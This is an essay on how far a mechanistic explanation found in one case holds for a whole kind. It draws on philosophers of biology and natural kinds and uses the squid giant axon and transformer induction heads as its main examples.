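# How far an explanation found in one case holds for a whole kind: model organisms and neural network components

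## The problem of generalizing from one case

Scientists often work out an explanation in one case, or a few, and then apply it to a whole kind. A physiologist may record from the nerves of one species and draw conclusions about nerves in general, or a geneticist may study one strain of mouse and draw conclusions about mammals. Biologists call a species a model organism when they study it intensively, expecting the findings to hold for other species. Similarly, researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks now analyse one trained network, find a part with an identifiable job, and make claims about language models in general. The source case is the system in which someone worked out an explanation, a target case is a system to which someone extends it, and the scope of the claim is the range of cases and conditions it covers.

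In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an account of the nerve impulse based on experiments on the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre across, which is wide enough for an electrode to fit lengthwise inside. They held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at chosen values, measured the current, and separated out two flows of ions. A rise in voltage first opens the membrane to sodium ions, which rush in and push the voltage up further. A moment later the sodium flow shuts off and potassium ions flow out, which brings the voltage down again. Their equations for the two flows reproduced the shape of the impulse and came close to its speed.

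The other finding concerns the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of components that their group at the AI company Anthropic had first found in transformers with only two layers. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, the two components together make the model more likely to predict B next. The group named the second component an induction head.

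Both explanations are what Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, call mechanistic: they identify the parts, what the parts do and how they are organized to produce the phenomenon. Both also come from unusual specimens. The squid's axon is hundreds of times as wide as most axons in a human brain, and the two-layer transformers lacked a whole class of component that working language models have. Hodgkin and Huxley did not examine human axons, and nobody has analyzed the components of most language models now in use. The problem is what either finding justifies believing about human axons or those models.

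### Mill's puzzle

In *A System of Logic*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough to support a universal conclusion, when countless instances sometimes do little to establish one. Whoever could answer, he wrote, "has solved the problem of induction." When a chemist announces a new substance and its properties, anyone who trusts the chemist's accuracy accepts at once that every other sample will behave the same way, though the evidence is a single instance. In contrast, every crow reported since the beginning of the world had been black, yet Mill thought that one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in some unexplored region would outweigh all those reports. Europeans had believed on equally uniform experience that all swans were white, and they were wrong.

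The number of instances cannot be what matters most. Mill, following Francis Bacon, used the term "induction by simple enumeration" for accepting whatever has held in every known instance. He allowed it only where we have reason to think that we would have heard of any exception. Europeans who believed that all swans were white had no reason to think they would have heard of black swans elsewhere.

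Appealing to the uniformity of nature does little to justify generalizing from one case. Mill granted that every induction, written out in full, has this principle as its ultimate premise. But he held that people arrive at the principle by generalizing from narrower regularities, so it cannot prove them. Each induction also depends on a more specific premise. To get from the deaths of John and Peter to the mortality of mankind, one needs the premise that what is true of John and Peter in this respect is true of everyone, and in a bad generalization the premise of this kind is false. Mill wrote that what is true of one case is true of all cases of a certain description, and "the only difficulty is, to find what description." He added in a footnote that the uniformity need only hold within the class of phenomena in question. A physiologist who generalizes from the squid therefore needs a reason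 to think that axons are alike in how they carry impulses, but does not need to show that the rest of nature is uniform.

The chemist's case also shows the difference between doubting that an experiment was done properly and doubting that its result holds for other samples. On Mill's account, someone who waits for the chemist's experiment to be repeated has only the first doubt, and is sure that a proper experiment would settle the matter for all samples. Rerunning an analysis on the same trained network, which anyone with a copy can do, helps check whether the analysis was done properly, but not whether a different network has the same parts.

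Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, quoted Mill's question and proposed that much of the answer lies in beliefs about how much a given kind of thing varies. To test whether people reason this way, they studied 46 introductory psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had taken no college statistics course. Each student imagined exploring a little-known Pacific island and finding a blue bird, called the shreeble, that nests in a eucalyptus tree; an obese, brown-skinned man of the Barratos tribe; and a rare element, floridium, that burns with a green flame and conducts electricity. Some students read about one instance of each, some about three and some about twenty, and all the instances in a sample had the same properties. The students then estimated what percentage of all shreebles, Barratos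 men or floridium samples would have each property, and gave their reasons.

The students' most common estimate for both properties of floridium was 100 per cent, whether they had read about one sample or twenty. For obesity, they generalized cautiously from one man and more boldly as the sample grew. Their estimates from a single piece of floridium were higher than those from twenty obese men, twenty blue shreebles or twenty shreebles nesting in eucalyptus trees. When giving their reasons, 31 of the 46 students appealed to the sameness of the element for each property of floridium. For obesity, only 5 appealed to sameness, while 31 mentioned some source of variation, and those 31 estimated on average that 53 per cent of the men were obese.

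The study used the same Barratos man for two questions. On skin colour, the students generalized from him as readily as from the floridium, and 100 per cent was again the most common answer. So how alike people believe the members of a kind to be depends on the property in question. "Are people alike?" and "Are language models alike?" have no useful answer until someone specifies the property.

The study examines how people reason, not whether their beliefs about variability are right, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. Nisbett and colleagues also describe an experiment by George Quattrone and Edward Jones, in which students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a student make a choice and then guessed what a hundred others had chosen. They generalized more strongly about the other university than about their own. Quattrone and Jones had predicted this because they thought people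 know less about the variety in groups they don't belong to. A repetition at Michigan found a difference of about the same size, but it had fewer subjects and the result was only marginally significant. If Quattrone and Jones's explanation is right, a researcher who has looked closely at very few networks is liable to underestimate how much they vary, which is a reason to measure variability where possible.

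### What an induction head does

A language model takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A transformer does this in layers. At each token's position it holds a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. In the standard design, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, a layer has two sorts of unit. Attention heads move information from some positions to others. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the contents of each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the contents after layer $\ell$ are

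$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is what the previous layer left, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total once that output is in. Because everything enters by addition, researchers can ask how much each unit contributed.

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the contents of each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can read from, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much of each position's value it copies to the current position.

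Most of what researchers claim to find inside a network is either a feature or a circuit. A feature is a pattern of activity that goes with some concept and that changes the network's behaviour accordingly when researchers strengthen or suppress it. The pattern is often a direction in the space of those lists of numbers. Researchers turned to such patterns because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A component may be a neuron, a head, a feature or a whole circuit.

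The induction head is the second head in a two-head circuit. A short example from Olsson and colleagues, with the positions numbered, can show how the circuit works: The (1) cat (2) sat (3) on (4) the (5) mat (6) . (7) The (8) cat (9). The network has to predict token 10.

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it. Position 3 now holds "sat" and also a trace of "cat".
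2. At position 9 the induction head forms a query from the current token, "cat". The query matches the key at position 3, because of the trace that the first head left there.
3. The induction head copies "sat" from position 3 to position 9, and this raises the probability of "sat" as token 10.

Once "sat" has been added, the same two heads promote "on", and the process repeats through the rest of the sentence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because position 3 initially holds no information that it follows "cat". The network in that paper is about as simple as a source case can be. It has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs, and it was trained on made-up sequences of items and labels.

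The rule works whatever A and B are, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the usual measurement. The experimenters generate a random string of tokens, repeat it, and record how much of a head's attention, at each token of the second copy, goes to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average over a thousand strings is the head's induction score, which is between 0 and 1 and measures only the head's behaviour. Olsson and colleagues also defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because tracing the computation through the weights is much harder in large networks. They treated it as a further claim that the heads they found this way work like those in the small networks.

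Researchers test whether a component matters for a behaviour by switching it off and seeing what changes. This is called ablation, and it follows the same logic as knocking out a gene in a mouse. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave three language models artificial token sequences whose pattern they could learn only from the sequence itself, then set the output of every induction head to zero. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fell to chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads, chosen at random, did little or no harm. The 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance, so some other component must have done part of the task there. An explanation that seemed complete for the two smaller models was therefore incomplete for the largest, even on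 the same task.

### One network or networks in general

Training starts from random parameters set by a seed, so two runs with the same design and data but different seeds produce different networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies an individual network by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Changing any of these produces a new individual, and which findings still hold for it is an open question.

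Whether that question matters depends on the researcher's aim. Idiographic inquiry aims to describe an individual, as a biographer does, or a doctor diagnosing a patient, while nomothetic inquiry aims to make general claims. A researcher who has mapped a circuit in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is done if the aim was to describe GPT-2. If the aim was to learn about language models in general, the map is one data point, and Trott asks which other models are likely to have the same circuit and what would justify saying so.

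He judges that interpretability research is, arguably, nomothetic, and the aims that researchers state support this view. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) want to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, control their behaviour, and predict how they will act in new situations and when a network in training will acquire an ability. Predictions about a network that is still being trained have to rest on evidence from other networks. Researchers also have a practical reason to generalize, because analysing a network is slow and developers keep releasing new ones. Olsson and colleagues said explicitly that they wanted to understand the largest language models and had no special interest in two-layer ones. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of the ability of transformers of any size to predict better as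 a text goes on. They graded their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only networks and as correlational in large ones.

Some work is idiographic, aiming to explain a single case. For example, a company auditing a model before release needs to understand that particular model. Limiting a claim to one network narrows the problem of generalizing but does not remove it, because the auditor still tests some inputs and draws conclusions about the rest. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood only when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal.

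To support a claim about many networks, a statistician would first suggest drawing a representative sample. Trott points out that nobody has said what a representative sample of language models would be, or what population it would represent. The population that the studied cases come from, and that the claim is meant to cover, is the reference class. Unless it is specified, "language models have induction heads" could be a claim about published English-language transformers of moderate size, or about every network that anyone might ever train to predict text.

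To generalize from a source case to a kind, a researcher therefore has to start by stating the claim and its scope. The next step is to specify the kind, which draws on philosophers' theories of kinds and, for networks, requires deciding when components in different networks count as the same component. The researcher also needs a reason to expect the members of the kind to be alike, as Mill's chemist had for his samples and the swan-watchers lacked for their swans. This affects the choice of system too, since physiologists picked the squid for its wide axon, which is no evidence that the squid is typical. Some target cases are hard to study directly, and extending a causal claim to them raises a difficulty that is central to the philosopher Daniel Steel's account of extrapolation. Where researchers can inspect the targets, as they can with many published networks, they can test the claim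 across a large number of them, and they have begun to do so for induction heads. The last step is to word the conclusion so that it claims no more than the earlier steps support.

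## Stating how general the claim is

The sentence "language models have induction heads" can mean that any network wired in the way just described will continue a sequence it has seen before, or that most language models are wired that way. A language model without induction heads would be evidence against the second claim but would have no bearing on the first. People also call an explanation general because it still holds when someone changes the system, or because it leaves out enough detail to fit many dissimilar systems. Evidence for one kind of generality often does little to support another, so researchers have to say which kind they mean.

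### Regularities and distributions

In *Causal Regularities in the Biological World of Contingent Distributions*, the philosopher of biology Waters (1998) examines a physiology textbook's statement that the major arteries have a thick elastic layer that lets them expand when blood enters them. He finds two generalizations in it. The first is that the major arteries contain a lot of elastin. Waters calls this a distribution because it describes where a tissue occurs. The second is that elastin-rich vessels expand when the pressure inside them rises and contract when it falls. He calls this a causal regularity, and it holds of anything with the right internal make-up.

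Veins contain little elastin, which limits the distribution but doesn't weaken the regularity. The regularity implies that veins would stretch too if they had as much elastin as arteries. If elastic arteries disappeared through evolution, the distribution would no longer hold, but a vessel built like one would still stretch. The two also need different explanations, since the make-up of the vessels explains why they stretch, and evolutionary history explains why so many animals have them.

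A claim about a distribution must state its domain, which in Waters's examples may be a continent, a habitat, a group of species, part of an embryo or a period of time. For networks, the domain is the reference class that Trott found nobody had specified. A claim about a causal regularity must instead describe the make-up of the things it covers, and such descriptions are hard to get right. An artery with defective elastin may not expand, so the textbook sentence is strictly false. Waters replies that the defective artery is a counterexample only to the sentence, not to the regularity, which applies to a messier kind that the words "high content of elastin" roughly describe.

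This reply seems to make refutation too easy to avoid, since anyone can say that an awkward case never belonged to the kind. Waters admits that this is possible but points out that a regularity saved this way explains less. If laboratories kept finding elastin-rich arteries that failed to expand, someone could save the regularity by excluding them all from the kind, but it would then no longer explain how blood circulates in the animals with those arteries. Someone could likewise protect "induction heads promote the token that came next last time" by not counting any head that does something else as an induction head, but the claim would then apply to fewer and fewer of the heads that people find.

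Some general patterns have different causes in different cases. One variant of a gene is dominant over another when an organism with both shows the trait of the first. Several molecular mechanisms produce this pattern, so Waters classes the "law of dominance" as a functional generalization, one that describes similar behaviour with dissimilar causes. The early geneticist William Bateson had instead held that every dominant variant contains something the recessive one lacks. The discovery that a variant can be dominant over one variant and recessive to another counted against this view.

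Induction heads could also turn out to work in several ways, since researchers identify them in large networks only by whether they score highly on behavioural tests. If they do, statements about "induction heads" are generalizations about what the heads do, and tracing the mechanism in one head does not show how another works.

### How accidental the distribution is

The philosopher John Beatty gave a reason to be wary of distributions. In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995), he argues that every generalization about living things is one of two kinds. Some are mathematical, physical or chemical, or follow from such generalizations plus initial conditions. The rest are distinctively biological and describe contingent outcomes of evolution. Beatty concludes that there are no laws of biology, since a law is supposed to be more than something that happens to be true.

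One of his examples is the Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions that help oxygen-using organisms get energy from carbohydrates. Given the right enzymes and temperature, the reactions follow from chemistry, but these organisms have the enzymes because of their evolutionary history, and some of them take a different route that skips two of the steps.

Beatty uses "contingent" in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the conditions that made a trait common may change, and the trait may then become rare. In the stronger sense, evolution can produce different results from the same starting point under the same selection pressures, because useful mutations arise in no fixed order and there is usually more than one way to perform a function. For example, Darwin thought orchids had descended from a single form and had all needed insects to cross-fertilize them, yet different species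 had adapted different parts of the flower for this purpose. Similarly, Bergmann's rule, that warm-blooded animals tend to be larger in colder climates, has many exceptions because thicker fur and burrowing also keep an animal warm.

Waters accepts all this for distributions but denies that it affects causal regularities. Mendel's law of segregation says that each of an organism's two copies of a gene goes into half of its sex cells. Waters reads the law as being about organisms with a certain hereditary machinery, so an organism with different machinery is not a counterexample, just as a rubber eraser is not a counterexample to the law that copper conducts electricity.

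Beatty knew this argument from a manuscript by Waters and had already answered it. He granted that someone might write a true law stating which traits develop from which genes in which environments. But to keep further evolution from making the law false, they would have to include every interacting gene and condition. The more complete that list became, the more the law would read like a chain of chemical reactions, which Beatty saw no reason to call biology. Waters admits that causal regularities are easy to come by. Even a blade of grass with a single yellow dot presumably falls under one.

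Waters and Beatty disagree largely about whether the surviving regularities should be called biological laws. Reutlinger, in *Natural Law and Universality in the Philosophy of Biology*, goes further than either and disputes that biological generalizations are historical and contingent at all. Waters and Beatty agree that working out a mechanism does not show how common it is, and that two systems facing the same problem may solve it differently. Those points are more useful than the dispute over laws to someone generalizing from one case.

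Researchers can test for contingency more directly in neural networks than biologists usually can in organisms. Beatty opens his paper with Stephen Jay Gould's picture of evolution as a videotape that would end differently each time it was replayed. Nobody can replay the evolution of the vertebrates, but a researcher with enough computing power can retrain a network from a new seed while keeping the design, data and training objective fixed. A circuit is contingent in something like Beatty's stronger sense if different seeds produce different circuits for the same job, and in something like his weaker sense if every seed produces the same circuit but it disappears when the training data change.

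Contingency also comes in degrees. Woodward (2001) describes the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's proposal to replace the choice between "law" and "accident" with a scale on which generalizations that depend on more stable conditions are better guides to new cases. The textbook chapter *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models* takes a similar view and calls the graded property resilience. It illustrates the old dichotomy with two statements: no sphere of uranium-235 is a mile across, because one that size would explode, and no sphere of gold is a mile across, apparently by chance. Mitchell observed that even the statement about gold is not so accidental, given how gold forms in our universe.

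Kleiber's law is an intermediate case. It relates an animal's metabolic rate $R$ to its body mass $M$:

$$R = cM^{3/4},$$

where $c$ differs somewhat between groups of animals and the exponent stays the same. For decades nobody knew why the relation held. Then researchers derived it from general features of the networks that carry substances round the body, such as blood vessels, together with the assumption that these networks are as efficient as possible. So the derivation also shows where to expect exceptions, namely in animals whose transport networks are inefficient. A claim about induction heads would be much more useful if it came with the same sort of information, saying which changes to training would make the heads disappear.

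### Many changes or many systems

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that an explanation is deeper when its generalization would still hold under more changes to the system being explained. They agree with earlier philosophers that greater generality makes an explanation deeper, but argue that those philosophers were wrong to measure generality by how many other systems a generalization covers.

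An explanation, in their scheme, uses a relation $Y = g(X_1, \ldots, X_n)$ between the thing to be explained and the things it depends on. Their simplest example is the height $Y$ of a plant that receives an amount $X_1$ of water and $X_2$ of fertilizer:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U,$$

where $U$ covers unknown sources of error. This is nowhere near a law of nature. It still explains something if it says correctly, for at least some changes in water or fertilizer, how much taller or shorter the plant would have been. An account of the physiology of growth would be deeper, because it would go on giving right answers in conditions where the simple sum fails.

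Galileo's law of free fall gives the distance $h$ in metres that an object falls in $t$ seconds near the Earth's surface as $h = 4.9t^2$. For falls that are short compared with the size of the planet, Newton's theory gives

$$h = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{GM}{R^2}\,t^2,$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ and $R$ are now the planet's mass and radius. Galileo's law treats the Earth as a fixed background. Newton's formula says what would happen if the Earth were heavier or smaller, and it gives about 1.9 in place of 4.9 for Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward regard this as perhaps the most basic way for an explanation to gain depth. It includes, as a variable, something that the shallower explanation had taken for granted.

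Newton's theory also applies to more systems than Galileo's law does, so this example cannot show which sort of generality makes an explanation deeper. Two other examples can show this. In the first, a law that combines Galileo's law with the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of gases covers both falling bodies and gases, but it is no better than Galileo's law alone at explaining why a stone took three seconds to fall. The second compares two imaginary neural circuits, one so well conserved by evolution that both snails and humans have it, and the other found in a single species of snail. If the generalizations about each circuit hold under exactly the same changes to its structure, Hitchcock and Woodward see no reason to say that the widespread circuit gives the deeper explanation.

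Waters reaches a similar conclusion about scope from the history of genetics. Fruit flies with two copies of a certain mutant gene develop white eyes, and such flies are rare outside laboratories. The regularity was still very important to classical genetics, because geneticists combined it with others to explain patterns of inheritance and used it to locate genes on chromosomes. Waters names three factors that give a regularity its explanatory significance: its scope, how well it fits with other regularities, and how far scientists can explain it by the interaction of parts. In this case at least, he counts scope as the least important.

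A researcher can therefore establish depth, in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, within a single network by changing its inputs and components and checking the explanation's predictions. These tests do not show whether the explanation holds for other networks, just as even a very deep account of a circuit found only in the snail would not explain anything about human beings.

Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, defended the opposing view, that science explains by unifying. We understand more when we derive descriptions of many phenomena by "using the same patterns of derivation again and again", because we then have to accept fewer facts without explanation. On this view, it matters that snails and human beings share a circuit. Hitchcock and Woodward object that Kitcher cannot allow for shallow explanations. He has to say that a less unified account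 explains nothing when a more unified one is available, because otherwise he cannot rule out explaining a man's failure to become pregnant by the birth control pills he took. Galileo's law would then explain nothing once we have Newton's laws, which is hard to believe.

That objection is a good reason not to use unification to measure how deep a single explanation is, but a weaker reason to doubt that unification is worth having. Someone who learns that one circuit does the same job in snails and humans has only one mechanism to explain when there might have been two, even if their explanation of the snail is no deeper than before.

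Unification has supporters in interpretability too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list it among the virtues that current methods often neglect, and define it for an explanation $E$ and observations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ as

$$\mathrm{Unif}(E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}\right].$$

This measures how much more probable $E$ makes the observations together than it would if they were unrelated, averaged over the data one might observe. But all the observations could come from one network, so an explanation can score well by connecting a thousand facts about GPT-2 and still apply to no other network.

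### How much detail can go

In Michael Strevens's *Depth* (2008), generality results from leaving out irrelevant detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, his account starts with all the physical influences on an event and removes whatever is not needed to guarantee that the event occurs. When a rock breaks a window, many influences affect only how the glass breaks, so an explanation of why it broke at all should leave them out. The remaining explanation will also fit many other broken windows.

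Strevens's view conflicts less than it seems to with that of Hitchcock and Woodward, for whom Newton's explanation improves on Galileo's by including more. They add variables on which the outcome depends, and Strevens removes details that make no difference to it. Both views allow fairly abstract explanations to be good. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that an account like Hitchcock and Woodward's explains why people prefer abstract explanations only up to a point.

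Biologists often state their results at that middle level. The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver used the term "mechanism schema" for an abstract description of a mechanism that can be filled in with the details of a particular case. A standard example is "DNA → RNA → protein", which covers an enormous range of cases because it names no gene, organism or enzyme. It does not fully cover retroviruses, which first copy their RNA into DNA, so a schema for them needs an extra step.

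Philosophers disagree about whether leaving out detail makes an explanation worse. Hodgkin and Huxley explained the nerve impulse partly by the opening and closing of channels in the membrane, but they didn't say what molecular mechanism opened and closed them. Craver calls their account a mechanism sketch for that reason, and thinks a full explanation would supply the missing parts. His critics reply that an explanation can be just as good, or better, with detail left out. The omission helps anyone extending the account beyond the squid, because the equations can hold for axons whose channels differ in molecular detail.

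The induction circuit shows where the advantage runs out. Take the sentence about the cat, and remove detail from the explanation in four stages.

1. Leave out which layers and heads are involved. The explanation can now apply to other seeds, and it accounts for the prediction of "sat" as well as it did before.
2. Replace "attention head" with "component". One component leaves a trace of "cat" at the position of "sat", and another uses the trace to find that position and copies "sat" forward. This could apply to networks that are not transformers. It still says what would happen if someone erased the trace, which is that the network would no longer find "sat" in this way.
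3. Leave out the trace, and say only that some component finds the token after the earlier "cat" and copies it. A network might do this by finding the earlier "cat" and then moving one position forward. The description fits that network too, and for that reason can no longer say what erasing the trace would do.
4. Say that something in the network makes the token that followed last time more likely. This fits every network that continues repeated sequences, however it does so. It has become a description of the behaviour that the circuit was supposed to explain.

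The scope grows or stays the same at each stage. The explanation loses nothing at the first stage. At the third, it can be used to answer fewer questions about the effects of changes, and at the fourth, it no longer contains any information about the mechanism. A schema still explains an outcome as long as it identifies something inside the system and describes how changing it would affect the outcome.

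Strevens adds a restriction that prevents some problems at the third stage. A rock and a sonic boom can each break a window, but he does not allow a single explanation that says "a rock or a sonic boom", because the physical processes are too different. He does allow a scientist to treat differing details as a black box, provided that the explanation presupposes a suitable mechanism inside. *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* likewise treats a generalization that holds across very different mechanisms as an incomplete explanation until someone explains why it holds in all of them. Physicists can do this for some very different materials that behave alike near a change of phase. The fact that networks produce the same text does not show that it can be done for them.

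### Six claims about one induction head

Suppose a researcher has found an induction head, H, in a network, N. The researcher could then make at least six claims, each of which could be wrong in a different way.

1. *On the prompts tested, H found the token that had followed the current token earlier, and made it more likely to come next.* A measuring error would refute this. So would switching H off and finding the token just as likely, unless another component had taken over H's job. Even claims about one network can be hard to settle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams whose explanations of the same network both appeared valid and contradicted each other.
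2. *H does this on any text in which the current token has appeared before.* A type of text on which H does something else would refute this. Computer code is one place to look, and so is a long passage in which "the" has already appeared forty times with forty different successors. The usual induction score uses only random tokens, so a head could score close to 1 and behave differently on ordinary prose.
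3. *Networks trained like N from other seeds have induction heads.* One seed without any would refute this if the claim is about all seeds. The head may turn up in a different layer each time, so the researcher first has to decide what counts as finding it again.
4. *Networks of N's design have induction heads at other sizes.* A size at which they are missing would refute this. The two-head circuit cannot exist in a network with one layer, so the claim needs a lower limit from the start.
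5. *Networks of N's design have induction heads whatever text they learn from.* A network that learned from text with very little repetition, and had no such heads, would refute this.
6. *Transformers that predict text have induction heads.* This covers changes of architecture as well as of seed, size and data. If it means all transformers, the one-layer network already refutes it. If it means nearly all, or nearly all of those in use, only a count over a stated population can refute it.

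The second claim is about many inputs to one network, and the last four are about many networks. Showing that an explanation holds across inputs does not show that it holds across networks, or the reverse. H might copy correctly on every text anyone tries, while no network trained from another seed has a similar head. Every network might have a head that scores well on random tokens, while those heads behave quite differently on prose. The claims about networks also do not form a strict sequence. A team that has trained fifty seeds of one small network has good evidence for the third claim and none for the fourth or fifth.

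The list omits Waters's causal regularity because it is not about how many networks have the circuit. Here, the regularity would be that any network containing the two-head circuit will tend to continue repeated sequences. If a network had both heads working but no such tendency, perhaps because later layers cancelled what the heads added, that would be evidence against the regularity. Researchers could test this in a network they had wired by hand, even if training never produced one like it.

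All six claims also leave open how much of a network's behaviour the heads account for. Beatty observed that biologists often have similar disputes, in which they may agree that a mechanism exists but disagree about what share of the cases it covers. He called these relative significance controversies. Olsson and colleagues' proposal about how much induction heads contribute is a claim about relative significance within each network, so finding the heads in every transformer would not establish it. The 3-billion-parameter model's partial success without them does not refute it either, because that result concerns one artificial task.

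## Deciding what makes a kind

To find out whether other networks have induction heads, researchers need a rule for what counts as one, and that rule affects what they can infer from finding one. If any head with a high induction score counts, finding one in another network does not by itself show that it relies on a trace left by an earlier head. A rule that requires the trace makes that inference safe, but researchers then have to look for the trace before calling anything an induction head.

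Some groupings support many inferences and others almost none. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, contrasts gold with dirt. Gold melts at 1337 kelvin and has a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre under standard conditions, so someone who identifies a sample as gold learns a good deal about it. Dirt may be sand, oil or soot, and its samples share little except being unwanted where they are, which is roughly what the word means. Philosophers call groupings like gold natural kinds, and use Nelson Goodman's word "projectible" for predicates that support inferences from observed cases to new ones. They disagree about what the members of a natural kind must have in common.

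### Clusters kept together by a mechanism

On an older view, every natural kind has a definition that fits all its members and nothing else. Species fit this view badly. Cats typically have tails, for example, but Manx cats don't. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that a grouping without such a definition has its basis in people rather than nature. Boyd (1991) replied in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that such a grouping can have a basis in nature too.

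Boyd defines some kinds, including biological species, by a cluster of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that bring them together. He calls this a homeostatic property cluster, by analogy with the processes that keep body temperature steady. In a species that reproduces sexually, for example, interbreeding spreads genes between populations and helps keep the animals alike in anatomy, physiology and behaviour. A member can lack some of the properties, and scientists have to find out which ones matter and how much. A population partway to becoming a new species may be neither clearly inside the original species nor clearly outside it. Boyd thinks a sharper definition would be misleading, because new species form through such intermediate populations.

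The account explains why a few properties can be good evidence for others. A doctor who recognizes a disease from some of its symptoms can often predict other symptoms and how the patient will respond to treatment. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) argues that the underlying disease process is a mechanism that makes the symptoms and the response to treatment occur together.

Boyd also allowed that convention plays a larger part in some definitions than in others. The definition of "gene" should owe little to convention, because biologists use the word to explain and predict, while the definition of "fish fork" can be almost entirely conventional. The definition of being legally married in New York State is mixed, since it involves both consent, which matters to explanations of behaviour, and rules about who counts as properly ordained clergy.

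### Lumping and splitting

If mechanisms hold kinds together, scientists should split a kind when different mechanisms produce its properties in different members, and lump two kinds together when the same mechanism underlies both. Memory is a standard example of splitting. Studies of patients such as Henry Molaison showed that structures in the medial temporal lobe support the conscious recall of facts and events, while other structures support other forms of memory.

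Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that this advice cannot settle disputes about classification as objectively as it seems to, because human conventions help determine which mechanisms define the kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

All three decisions arise for an induction head. Its ability to copy depends on the network's wiring, which training produced, so either the wiring or the training process could be the mechanism that defines the kind. Two heads might both match the current token to a trace of it but store the trace in different forms, and a researcher has to decide whether they work by the same type of mechanism. The researcher also has to decide where the mechanism begins. Two induction heads with identical weights may rely on different earlier heads to leave the trace. They could count as different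 if the mechanism includes the earlier head, but they count as the same if it includes only the induction head.

Defenders of Boyd reply that he never required one mechanism per kind, and that several usually work together to sustain a cluster of properties. On this view, finding a second mechanism is not by itself a reason to split a kind. But the reply doesn't settle which mechanisms to use when different ones would lead to different classifications.

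Craver also raises a regress problem. Two clusters belong to one kind if the same kind of mechanism explains them, but this requires an account of what makes two mechanisms the same kind. Appealing to a further mechanism raises the same question about that mechanism. Appealing to the same kinds of parts, activities and organization requires an account of kinds for those. Requiring one individual mechanism per kind would not help. The philosopher Matthew Slater points out that separate mechanisms maintain his liver cells and his wife's, so their liver cells would belong to different kinds.

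The regress may be less of a problem for transformers than for livers. The designers specified what every attention head computes, so nobody has to discover whether a query in one network is the same sort of thing as a query in another. But training sets the weights, and the design doesn't settle how similar two sets of weights must be for the heads to count as working the same way.

Human interests affect how we sort things into kinds, but they don't make kinds arbitrary. Suppose head A relies on the trace, while head B takes the other route, finding the earlier "cat" and moving one position forward. Someone who only wants to predict how the two networks continue a repeated sequence can treat the heads as one kind. But someone who plans to stop the copying by erasing the trace has to separate them, because the plan will work on A and fail on B however the heads are classified.

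So interests help decide which similarities matter, but the facts about those similarities do not depend on anyone's interests. This is compatible with much of what Boyd wanted. *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* goes further, arguing that environmental, ethical and political aims also matter to classification and that philosophers should drop the term "natural kinds" because it hides this. In practice, Craver's argument still means that two researchers may agree on every fact about how heads A and B work but disagree about whether they are the same kind of head, in which case further study of the mechanisms would not settle the disagreement.

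### Stability without a mechanism

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, keeps Boyd's clusters but drops the requirement that a mechanism maintain them. He argues that a mechanism is neither enough to make a cluster reliable nor always necessary.

To show that it is not enough, he imagines a guest room with a thermostat that keeps the temperature steady as long as it has power. If the wiring is bad and the room happens to stay warm all week, the thermostat is only part of the explanation, which must also cover why the power didn't fail. A robot that switches the thermostat back on would help only if the robot were reliable.

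Slater's case against necessity includes two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which look almost identical but do not interbreed. A biologist might reasonably treat their whole genus as a kind, yet interbreeding cannot explain why the two species stay alike. Slater suggests that they inherited their similarity from shared ancestors and that little has disturbed it since. Natural selection may even be making the members of a species less alike, but slowly enough that a doctor or conservationist can still rely on the species' typical traits.

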